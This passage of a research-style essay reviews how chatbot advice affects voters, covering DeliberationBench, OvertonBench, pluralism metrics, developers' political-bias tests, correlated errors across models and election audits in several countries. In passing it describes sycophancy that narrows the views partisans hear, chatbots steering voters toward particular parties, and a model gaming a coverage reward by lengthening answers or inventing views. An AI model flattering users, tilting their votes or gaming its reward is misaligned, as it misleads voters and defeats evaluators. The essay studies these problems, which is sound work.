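Deference is easiest to see when the advice is wrong. Researchers ask voters a factual question, such as whether a rent cap covers buildings finished after 2020. The adviser then gives some of them an incorrect answer, and the researchers ask everyone again. They measure deference as the share of initially correct voters who switch to the wrong answer after getting the advice, minus the share who switch without it.

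The same experiment must also include correct advice, because otherwise voters who ignore all advice would look ideal. If voters follow 60 percent of the correct advice and 55 percent of the wrong advice, they are mostly deferring to the adviser. If they still follow 60 percent of the correct advice but only 15 percent of the wrong advice, something is helping them tell the two apart. Some studies of AI panels express such rates as reliance ratios.

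When a study tests only good advice, deference can look like learning. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and the researchers recorded whether participants switched to the consensus view among academic economists. This is a sensible measure of persuasion toward a reference answer, but it would fail as a test of independence because a person who believed everything ChatGPT wrote would get a perfect score.

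Wrong advice can also mislead someone who is reasoning well. If the adviser invents a clause in the ballot measure, a voter with no other source may have good grounds for believing it. Researchers can partly distinguish deference from misled reasoning if they give some voters only a wrong verdict and others a wrong verdict with a checkable argument and a copy of the measure. Voters who follow the bare verdict are deferring, but those who follow the argument may be deferring or may have checked it badly. This method doesn't work for questions of value, where researchers have no wrong answer to plant.

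### Reasoning without the adviser, and the feeling of agency

Independent reasoning includes being able to explain and revise a view alone, so it makes sense to test voters after they have stopped using the adviser. A few weeks later, researchers could ask each voter to justify their position on the rent cap and respond to an objection. Checking only whether the opinion lasted is not enough, because a voter may remember the conclusion and forget every reason for it.

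A voter may also have memorised the adviser's reasons, so a harder test is to change the facts and see whether the voter's opinion changes in line with their own reasons. For example, someone who opposed a rent cap because it would discourage building should reconsider on learning that it exempts new buildings, but someone who opposed it because they think owners have a right to set rents has no need to. Many voters who rely on a party or a newspaper would also struggle with this test. People who write fluently will tend to do better on any such test, so the scores mean little without a comparison group that never had the adviser.

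Asking people whether the decision felt like their own is much easier. Their answers matter in their own right, since few people want an adviser that makes them feel managed, but they are weak evidence about influence. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), participants discussed policy with a chatbot and then rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable they found it. They rated DeepSeek V3.1 well on all three and GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most of the ratings, yet there was no significant overall difference in how the models changed people's views. The questions were not specifically about agency, but the results suggest that people's impressions of a conversation are a poor guide to how it affected their opinions.

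### DeliberationBench

Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench to judge whether a chatbot's influence on political views is good or bad without having to agree on which views are right. Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Researchers poll a random sample of citizens before and after they study balanced materials, question competing experts, and discuss an issue in small groups with people who disagree with them. Hewitt and colleagues argue that if chatbots change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, that is an initial reason to think their influence is legitimate.

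Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three polls, from the America in One Room series, covered taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy. The fourth, the Meta Community Forum, covered how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1.

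Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the chatbot for about 10 minutes on average. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone, and the suggested opening message asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. The other quarter, the control group, talked to a chatbot about travel, in case just using a chatbot might change people's views. This was a particular concern for the questions about chatbots.

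About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points for the chatbot proposals. Some of that movement occurred because people answer inconsistently when asked twice, but the shifts were significantly larger than in the travel group.

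For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the chatbot conversations with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). In the travel group there was no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so discussing the issue seems to have caused the association. The association also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion.

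After the chatbot conversations, the standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 points for the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 for the others, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers compared opinions before and after the conversations (p < 0.01), but not when they compared it with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore does not establish that discussing policy with a chatbot spreads opinions out. In an unplanned analysis, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but barely changed after the chatbot conversations (up 0.03, p = 0.71). The researchers suggest sycophancy as one explanation, since a chatbot may contradict its user less than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

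#### The claim about autonomy

Hewitt and colleagues write that their framework can help ensure that chatbots preserve "users' autonomy in forming their views." They argue that people in a deliberative poll change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse, so a chatbot that produces similar results plausibly influences people in the same way. Similar results are not enough to support that conclusion. A chatbot could read the reports of all four polls and tell every user, "People who studied this moved toward yes, so you should too." If users obeyed, their average opinions would track the polls almost perfectly, even though none of them had weighed any reasons.

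The comparison also uses averages, which can hide differences in how individuals changed their views. A poll average can rise by one point because half the participants found an argument convincing and moved by two, while the rest considered it and did not move. A chatbot can produce the same rise by moving everyone one point. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar outcomes do not imply similar mechanisms. They also note that a good chatbot might sometimes move people in the opposite direction from the poll, by telling them something that the poll's materials left out.

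All six models affected opinions in similar ways. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets (p = 0.01), and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the 12 tests. If voters would end up with much the same opinions whichever company built their chatbot, no single company is tilting the vote very far. But the six models could share a bias, and then spreading voters across them would do little to keep voters' errors independent. Also, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, which is too few to rule out modest differences.

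DeliberationBench is better evidence about the direction of influence than about independence. If deliberative polls do move people toward better answers, the chatbots may be a shared influence that makes hard questions easier, which would make a majority more likely to be right even while correlating its votes. The experiment did not include deliberately wrong advice or test what participants could explain once they no longer had the chatbot.

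### A trial that would measure all three kinds of independence

A single trial could fill these gaps by comparing the five kinds of reply to the rent cap question (verdict, balanced survey, Socratic dialogue, panel and fitted answer). Each kind would have three versions, built on models from different companies or, for the panel, on different sets of models. That makes 15 groups. A sixteenth group would read an official voter guide, and a seventeenth would get no help. The ballot measures should come from other states or past years, so that the experiment cannot change the result of a real election.

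To measure statistical independence, the researchers would write 40 factual questions with known answers and give each voter eight of them. With 2,000 voters in a group, each question would get 400 answers. For each group, the researchers would calculate how much accuracy on each question differs from the accuracy of voters who had no help, and how much more those differences vary across questions than chance would produce. Forty questions should be enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero. Comparing the three versions of each design would also show whether they go wrong on the same questions, and therefore whether using several models would help. The trial would need 34,000 people, compared with 19,145 in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

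Each voter would also get two factual questions on which the researchers had secretly altered the adviser to mislead. An adviser that gives verdicts would give a wrong one, a balanced survey would omit a crucial exemption, and a Socratic adviser would ask questions that assume something false. The researchers would measure deference by comparing how often voters follow these errors with how often they follow correct advice. They would leave these questions out of the correlation and correct the errors before voters went home.

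Testing voters' reasoning would require a second session a month later, without the adviser. Voters would explain their position on one of the unaltered measures, then learn a new fact about it and decide whether to change their minds. Raters who did not know which group a voter belonged to would judge whether the response fit the reasons the voter had given. In the same session, researchers could ask voters how much the decision felt like their own, mainly to find out whether that feeling predicts any of the other results.

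A test for steering would have voters rate two ballot measures on which the choice depends on values. On the first, half of each adviser group would get a version with hidden instructions to favour yes, and the other half a version with hidden instructions to favour no. A smaller gap between the halves would mean that the design is harder for its builder to tilt. The 22.7 points from Massachusetts would serve as a reference for open advocacy. On the second, the advisers would have no hidden instructions, and differences between the three companies' versions would reveal unplanned steering. Agreement on these ballot measures would not by itself count against an adviser.

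The researchers would have to follow up with everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using their adviser halfway through. Otherwise, a Socratic adviser that drives away impatient voters would get credit for the reasoning of those who stayed.

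## Tests of whether models present the range of reasonable views

A trial of balanced surveys of a political debate would be of little use if the surveys left out half the views. Researchers can check for such omissions without recruiting voters, by comparing a model's answer with a list of the views people hold. These tests don't measure how voters use the answer, so a model could get a perfect score even if its readers skimmed the answer and adopted the first view in it.

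### Coverage and validity

Sorensen and colleagues define an Overton-pluralistic answer as one that gives every reasonable view and nothing else, so a test needs two numbers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call them coverage and validity. If H is the set of views that people hold and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

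validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

where |M ∩ H| is the number of views that appear in both sets. Suppose Californians hold five views on the rent cap and a chatbot states six, of which four match. Coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, because the answer misses one view that people hold. Validity is 4/6, or 0.67, because two of the stated views have no real support. A chatbot that listed 20 positions could reach a coverage of 1 with a validity of only 0.25, leaving the voter to guess which five positions anyone believes.

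Scorers also have to decide when two sentences express the same view. "Caps discourage building" and "caps shrink the housing supply" are probably one view, so a scorer who counts them as two will give a repetitive answer too much credit.

### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage by asking people whether they could find their own view in a model's answer. Its test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions, of which 15 concern American political disputes such as gun control and tariffs and the rest concern broader values, including work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party.

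Each participant answered three of the questions in a sentence or two, then read answers from eight models and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Each participant also voted on at least ten statements by others. The researchers grouped people who voted similarly and counted each group as one view. The groups seem to reflect real differences of opinion, since participants approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group and 49 percent of those from outside it. An answer counted as representing a view if that group's average rating was at least 4.

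Adjusted for question difficulty, coverage ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. A model that represented exactly one view on each question would have scored 0.17. Together, the eight models' answers represented only 69 percent of the views. On the political questions alone, coverage ranged from 0.22 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.36 for OpenAI's o4-mini. On gun control, participants fell into six groups, and seven of the eight models represented none of them.

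These scores probably understate how many views the answers mention. If a chatbot gives the tenants' case one paragraph out of five, a committed supporter of the rent cap might reasonably rate the answer 3, and the test would then record a fair mention as an omission. A second version of the score, which weights each view by the number of people who hold it, gives a hint of this. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. It seems unlikely that the other seven models failed to mention the most popular view so often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

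Some of the groups are also very small. Each question had about 60 participants, and the political questions produced an average of 9.6 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented four of the eight views on whether Russia is an ally and scored 0.5, but about four people in total held those views, so its score weighted by group size was 0.07.

OvertonBench does not measure validity, so it does not penalize an answer for including views that nobody holds. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of which answers people approve of, objects that adding perspectives always raises an answer's score, even though a longer answer is harder to read.

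#### Coverage and neutrality

An answer can seem neutral and still leave most views out. A bland paragraph saying that rent caps have costs and benefits favours nobody, but a tenant who thinks housing is a right will not find that view in it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged how far models' answers leaned toward Democrats or Republicans. Models with higher coverage tended to be judged as leaning more toward Democrats (r = −0.41, where a lower slant score means a stronger Democratic lean). The comparison included only seven models, and a correlation that strong would turn up by chance more than a third of the time, so it is too early to say that improving on one measure worsens the other.

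#### Newer models and users who reveal their politics

Recruiting 1,208 people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. Its predictions for individuals were off by 0.66 points on average, barely better than the 0.70 they got by averaging the person's other ratings. It was much better at ranking models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, although it overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok 4 scored 0.35 on the political questions by this method, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro only 0.19.

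All of these scores come from questions that give the model no information about the user's politics. Real voters often reveal their politics, as Adam Johnson did early in his session with ChatGPT. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada and colleagues compared models' answers with the claims people make in natural online discussions. They found that coverage systematically fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs, which they attribute to sycophancy. Benchmark scores therefore likely overstate the coverage that partisans get when they reveal their views.

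### Prompting, combining models and training

The easiest way to get a model to present several views is to ask it to. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues tried this in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) with instructions such as "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." The gains were unreliable, and the answers often followed a rigid template of "on one hand", "on the other" and "therefore".

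For their own method, Feng and colleagues trained six copies of a small language model, each on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. When a user asks about a rent cap, for example, each of these community models writes a comment, and a larger base model summarises all six comments in one answer. Feng and colleagues tested the system on situations with a known list of relevant values, using software that checks whether a text implies a given statement. With the two base models they mainly studied, the system covered 28 and 50 percent more of the values than the best alternative.

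A developer can add an overlooked community by adding another small model, without retraining the base model, but someone first has to notice the gap. If none of the six models has learned how small landlords see the rent cap, the summary will probably omit their view, however fairly the base model treats the comments.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to give several views without being asked. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that answers with higher scores become more likely. Their procedure has five steps:

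1. Build lists of reference views. Fu and colleagues started from a dataset of social situations, with views that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed duplicates and had a model add views until each situation had at least five.
2. Train a separate program to recognise when two sentences express the same view.
3. Show the chatbot 16,000 sample answers, each containing a list of views and a readable summary, so that it learns the format.
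4. Have the chatbot write several answers to each question, and score them. Coverage of the reference views earns the most, with smaller rewards for avoiding repetition and keeping to the format. Each reference view can match only one sentence, so the chatbot can't earn credit for it twice.
5. Adjust the chatbot toward the answers that scored above the average for that question.

Without the reward for avoiding repetition, the chatbot learned to raise its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. Adding the reward stabilized their length. But the reward does not check whether a view is valid, so the chatbot can invent one without penalty as long as it doesn't repeat another.

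Fu and colleagues compared the methods on their own test situations, again using software to assess what a text implies. They also compared them on an adapted version of OvertonBench that used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of human raters.

| Method | Own test situations (out of 100) | OvertonBench, political questions | OvertonBench, all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several views | 27.3 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
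| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning, no such prompt | 47.2 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B as the base model | 39.2 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Training clearly helped, but the small model beat GPT-5.4 only on test situations like those it had trained on. GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead on OvertonBench. The reference views for the test situations, like those in the training data, were first generated by a language model, so a high score on these situations partly reflects one model's ability to predict what another would list. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups. No model they tested reached 0.4 on the political questions with any method.

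### Matching the spread of opinion

Tests of distributional pluralism measure whether a model gives each answer as often as people do, usually by comparing its answers with an opinion survey. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States, drawn from 15 Pew Research polls, and found large gaps.

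One common measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of proportions:

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the shares of people and of model replies that give answer y. Wu and Bodhwani show how a good score can hide a serious omission. If people split 70, 20 and 10 percent among three answers and a model splits 70, 30 and 0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that one person in ten would choose.

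A model can get a perfect overall score while reversing the views of each group. Suppose renters and owners are equally numerous, and 80 percent of renters but only 20 percent of owners support the rent cap. A model that shows 20 percent support when answering "as a renter" and 80 percent when answering "as an owner" still matches the electorate's 50–50 split, so the total distance is zero, even though the distance within each group is 0.6. An adviser that tailored its answers to the voter could therefore badly misrepresent both groups' views and still pass the test.

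Models also seem to give less varied responses than people on tasks other than surveys. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) compared five open models with people on creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They split the human responses into two equal samples and measured coverage, the share of the first sample that the second came close to. Coverage was about 89 percent on each task. The same number of responses from a single model averaged 35 to 47 percent, depending on the task, and the models fell furthest behind on unusual responses. Making a model's word choices more random raised its coverage to about half, though on the rope task more of its ideas then fell outside the human range. Pooling responses from the five models brought diminishing gains, and their coverage never matched that of the human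 sample.

These models were fairly small and none of the tasks was political, so the percentages are weak evidence about ballot advice. But the result for pooled models resembles the 69 percent ceiling in OvertonBench, and both suggest that different models tend to miss the same things.

Assistant training may improve the answer each voter reads but narrow the range of views that reaches the electorate as a whole. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett) re-examined the loss of variety that such training causes. It found that trained models drop irrelevant material and combine information that the model would have spread over several answers before training into one longer answer. A voter who asks once about the rent cap is better off with the longer answer. But if every voter gets much the same answer, they all miss whatever it leaves out.

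### Developers' rules and tests

AI companies mostly test whether a model treats left and right alike. Anthropic gives a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives the example of one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that the act weakens it. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged, whether they acknowledge counterarguments, and whether the tested model refused. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

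A supporter of the rent cap who asks for arguments in favour may get a persuasive essay, while an opponent who asks for arguments against gets an equally persuasive one. The model scores perfectly on even-handedness, although each voter would normally read only one side. The two kinds of test are only loosely connected. Llama 4 came far behind the other models on even-handedness, but one version of it had about average coverage in OvertonBench.

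The grade also depends on which model assigns it. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that Claude and GPT-5 sometimes disagreed about the same pair of replies, apparently because Claude gave more weight to whether the two had comparable substance and presentation. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic concedes there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

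Anthropic's instructions to Claude in late 2025 covered more than the test measures. According to Fortune, Anthropic told Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description as their own. OvertonBench's raters answer a similar question. Anthropic had also trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives", a rule that would constrain an adviser in Socratic mode.

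OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* comes closer to requiring several views within a single answer. It counts an answer as biased if it emphasises one perspective or omits others where several are legitimate, unless the user asked for one side. It also counts refusing a political question without a valid reason as bias. The Decoder reported that the test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from liberal to conservative. GPT-5 stayed mostly neutral but showed moderate bias mainly on emotionally charged prompts. Strongly liberal prompts drew more bias than conservative ones.

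Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta as saying it wanted Llama 4 to "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue" without favouring some views over others. Two sides may be too few, since a model could meet that goal on the rent cap without mentioning that the state might subsidise rents instead.

The US government set a different standard in July 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. It also forbids developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers, unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them. Balance here means the absence of deliberate slant, so a model that left out most views by accident could comply. The order's example of ideological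 dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, which comes from one side of politics. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warned that pressure to make chatbots more conservative would undermine trust in them. But when Brookings researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, they found that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington.

### Who decides which views are reasonable

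Every test of coverage needs a list of views, and whoever writes the list has some power over what voters read. OvertonBench takes its list from the public, which keeps companies from choosing it. But the list reflects what a few dozen Americans thought at one time, so it would omit a good argument that none of them had heard.

Peter and Devlin don't want private companies, many of them foreign, to choose which answers count as reasonable. They propose that democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a consortium of political parties supply a fixed set of sources, and that a voting adviser draw its reasonable answers only from those sources. Annotators from different political camps would keep the material up to date and mark where they disagree. Citizens and independent monitors would also take part so that no single institution dominated. A central authority could settle deadlocks.

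Parties have a clear advantage over AI companies because voters can punish parties, but they also have an interest in leaving views out. If every large party opposed public housing, a consortium of those parties might not list it among the answers to high rents. A public institution may answer to the same politicians. Outside monitors would help only if they could add views over the parties' objections. Peter and Devlin also want the adviser to respond consistently to all users, because careless wording could worsen bias. Consistency makes the adviser easier to inspect, but it also gives everyone the same omissions.

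Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, doubt that a list of views is the right form, because its boundaries are hard to draw and keep shifting, and it omits people's reasons for holding those views. They would attach each view to a role with its own duties and sources of knowledge. On the rent cap, the answer might explain the concerns of a tenant, a builder and a city budget officer. The system would record why it chose those roles so that people could contest the choice. They have not yet tested the idea, and choosing the roles raises the same dispute as choosing the views.

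The opposite criticism is that these tests encourage false balance, because a model rewarded for every view it includes will learn to give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. The unweighted OvertonBench score gives a position on gun control held by 5 percent of participants the same weight as one held by 61 percent. Defenders of plural answers can reply that including a view does not require giving it equal standing. An answer could state how much support each view has, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest. It could also present a harmful view as a risk or an objection, as Ratto and colleagues would allow.

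That reply works well for disputes about values but less well for those about facts. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, wide agreement is enough to make an answer reasonable, so a popular mistake about which buildings the rent cap exempts would belong in a balanced answer. It would make matters worse to report that 40 percent of voters believe the mistake, since readers may take popularity as a sign of truth. The answer would also have to say what the measure's text shows, even if that contradicts those voters.

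## Tests of how far different models give different advice

A model that leaves out half the views on the rent cap does less damage when other models leave out different ones. This is why people are commonly advised to use several models, but the advice depends on the models making different mistakes and on people spreading themselves across the models. Suppose ChatGPT overlooks the exemption for new buildings and Claude mentions it. A voter who asks both has a chance to notice the error, and if the electorate is divided between them, not everyone will share it. If both models overlook the exemption, a voter who asks both becomes more confident without learning about it.

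### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, they matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks.

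Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. A few questions may also have a mistake in the answer key, so two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. The comparison therefore doesn't show that models share more errors than voters who read the same newspaper do.

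The measure also has a limitation on yes-or-no ballot questions, such as whether the rent cap covers new buildings, because two wrong answers always match. For these questions, how often two models are wrong on the same question matters more.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It is the source of the 16–38 percent disagreement rate that Sasahara and colleagues cite, which is the share of questions on which two leading models gave different answers in MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. On GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions, the range was 17–32 percent. Yang and Wang emphasise that these rates are large for models with similar scores, but the rates are small compared with what independent errors would produce. Two models that are each right on 70 percent of ten-option questions would disagree on about half if they erred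 independently.

Suppose instead that the two models disagree on 30 percent of questions and that, when both are wrong, they give the same answer 42 percent of the time, as on HuggingFace. Then both are wrong on about 21 percent of questions, compared with 9 percent if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is almost 0.6, about the level that cut the majority's accuracy from 96 percent to 86 percent in the earlier calculation with two advisers. This is a rough illustration, because it combines figures from different sets of models, and part of the correlation comes from questions that are hard for everyone.

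*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on national law, a subject closer to ballot measures than what most benchmarks cover. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Weak models can lower a vote's accuracy even when their errors are unrelated, so the 87 percent figure is better evidence of shared mistakes than the vote's lower score. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right about as often, and a voter looking at the 15 answers would not know which to believe.

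### Shared data and shared lineage

Some of the overlap comes from shared companies and architectures. On HuggingFace, wrong answers matched about 7 percentage points more often when two models came from the same company and about 8 points more often when they had the same base architecture. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. Voters tend to want the best models, but these may add the least as second opinions. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has held, today's models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes are the same across models.

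Companies could produce similar models because they train on many of the same web pages, or on text generated by other companies' models. AI companies publish too little about their training data for anyone to confirm this. In the Helm data, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

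Voters often can't tell which company's model an AI product uses. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. The Dutch voting aid keus.nl uses Claude, according to a minister's answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), so a voter who checks its advice against Claude's is consulting the same model twice.

### Similarity of open-ended answers

Voters mostly ask open questions, and *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar different models' answers to such questions are. The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. To score how similar two answers were, they used software that converts each answer into numbers representing its meaning. The average score between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Some answers from different companies' models shared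 whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or AI-written training text as possible causes.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will look similar even if their ideas differ. When they scored the similarity of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, the median was about 0.7, roughly the bottom of the range Jiang and colleagues reported. This does not explain the whole effect, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. They leave open whether models' answers are more alike than people's, because neither team collected answers from people, who also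 compare time to a river.

A more basic weakness of similarity scores for political advice is that two answers about the rent cap can score as nearly identical even if only one mentions the exemption. OvertonBench is more informative because it checked for particular views. It found that many were missing even from the combined answers of its eight models.

### Parties that several chatbots overlook

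Election audits can show whether chatbots from different companies overlook the same parties. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), compared four chatbots with two established voting advice applications (VAAs). Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put one of two parties first in more than 56 percent of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent, although the comparison included 15 parties, according to Tech Policy Press. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that right-wing preferences tended to lead to the far-right PVV and left-wing ones to the alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. A right-wing voter who consulted a second chatbot would therefore often have been told to vote for the PVV again.

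Researchers in Denmark built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a voting advice application (VAA) and asked several models which party each voter should choose. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models recommended three parties disproportionately often, while some models never put Venstre, the Conservatives or the Denmark Democrats first. The researchers note that most chatbots learn mainly from English-language sources, so models from different companies may know equally little about Danish parties.

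In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, along with how much each voter cared about each issue. Gemini chose the same party as a standard matching formula for just under 70 percent of them. However, it recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with about 19 percent for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that small parties may appear less often in training data, which would affect other models too, but they tested only Gemini. Democracy Reporting International's *Inconsistent and Unreliable* covered four products, some of which share a model lineage, and found that Copilot, Perplexity and two versions of ChatGPT mostly left out the positions of Die Linke and the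 newer party BSW.

The clearest shared failure comes from Hungary. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) gave ChatGPT and Gemini sets of views that exactly matched a party's positions and asked each chatbot ten times for voting advice. Given the views of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT identified Fidesz as the best fit in half of its answers and Gemini in all of them. Given the views of Tisza, the main opposition party, ChatGPT never picked Tisza and Gemini picked it once. Tisza then won the April 2026 election with a two-thirds majority. Every answer to the Tisza profile discussed parties that were not running, so both models probably relied on outdated information about Hungarian politics.

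GMX, reporting on the final version of the study, puts ChatGPT's failure rate on the Tisza profile at 90 percent. Even at that rate, if a voter with Tisza's views had asked both chatbots, at least one would have recommended Tisza only about a fifth of the time.

### Useful and arbitrary differences

Other errors in the same campaign did differ between models. In a test described in *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, the fact-checking site Lakmusz put questions containing campaign messages to four chatbots. Grok repeated false or misleading parts of Fidesz's messages in five of eight answers, while Copilot repeated none. On Tisza's messages, Copilot made errors in five answers and Grok in one. Comparing Grok's answers with Copilot's would have exposed many of these mistakes.

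Only ChatGPT did better than either, with one error in total. But it had failed badly at recognising a Tisza voter a few weeks earlier, so a model's reliability on one task is weak evidence of its reliability on another.

Reliability also varies by place. Before the Scottish election of May 2026, the think tank Demos asked several AI services the same questions about three constituencies. Robinson's *A Scottish Post* reports errors in 9 percent of Grok's answers, 22 percent of Gemini's, 46 percent of ChatGPT's and 56 percent of answers from Replika, a companion chatbot. Grok, the most accurate in Scotland, was the least accurate on Fidesz's messages. These rates don't show whether the services failed on the same questions.

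BBC Wales tested leading chatbots with fictional voters before the Welsh election in the same month. Robinson reports that ChatGPT steered a floating voter toward Labour or Plaid Cymru, while Grok steered the same voter toward Reform UK. Labour and Plaid are left of centre, and Reform is well to the right. According to CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026), some chatbots at first refused to say whom to vote for, but all eventually gave a recommendation.

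The Welsh test also turned up factual errors that a second chatbot might have caught. Gemini named a politician who had died in 2025, and Claude wrongly said that Plaid's leader had stepped down. The split over the floating voter is less helpful. The apps gave the same voter two different recommendations, and someone without settled views has little basis for choosing between them. This kind of diversity may stop one company from moving all floating voters in the same direction, but it makes each voter's advice depend arbitrarily on which app they use, and they may not realise this.

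Advice can be just as arbitrary within one model. When Liberties' researchers repeated a prompt, ChatGPT's estimate of how well a voter matched the Socialist party MSZP went from 25–35 percent in one answer to 60–70 percent in another. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that this instability persisted when the study covered five parties' profiles. A contradiction between two chatbots may therefore be due to chance. To find out, researchers have to ask each model the same question many times and check whether answers differ more between models than within them.

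### Policy options for model diversity

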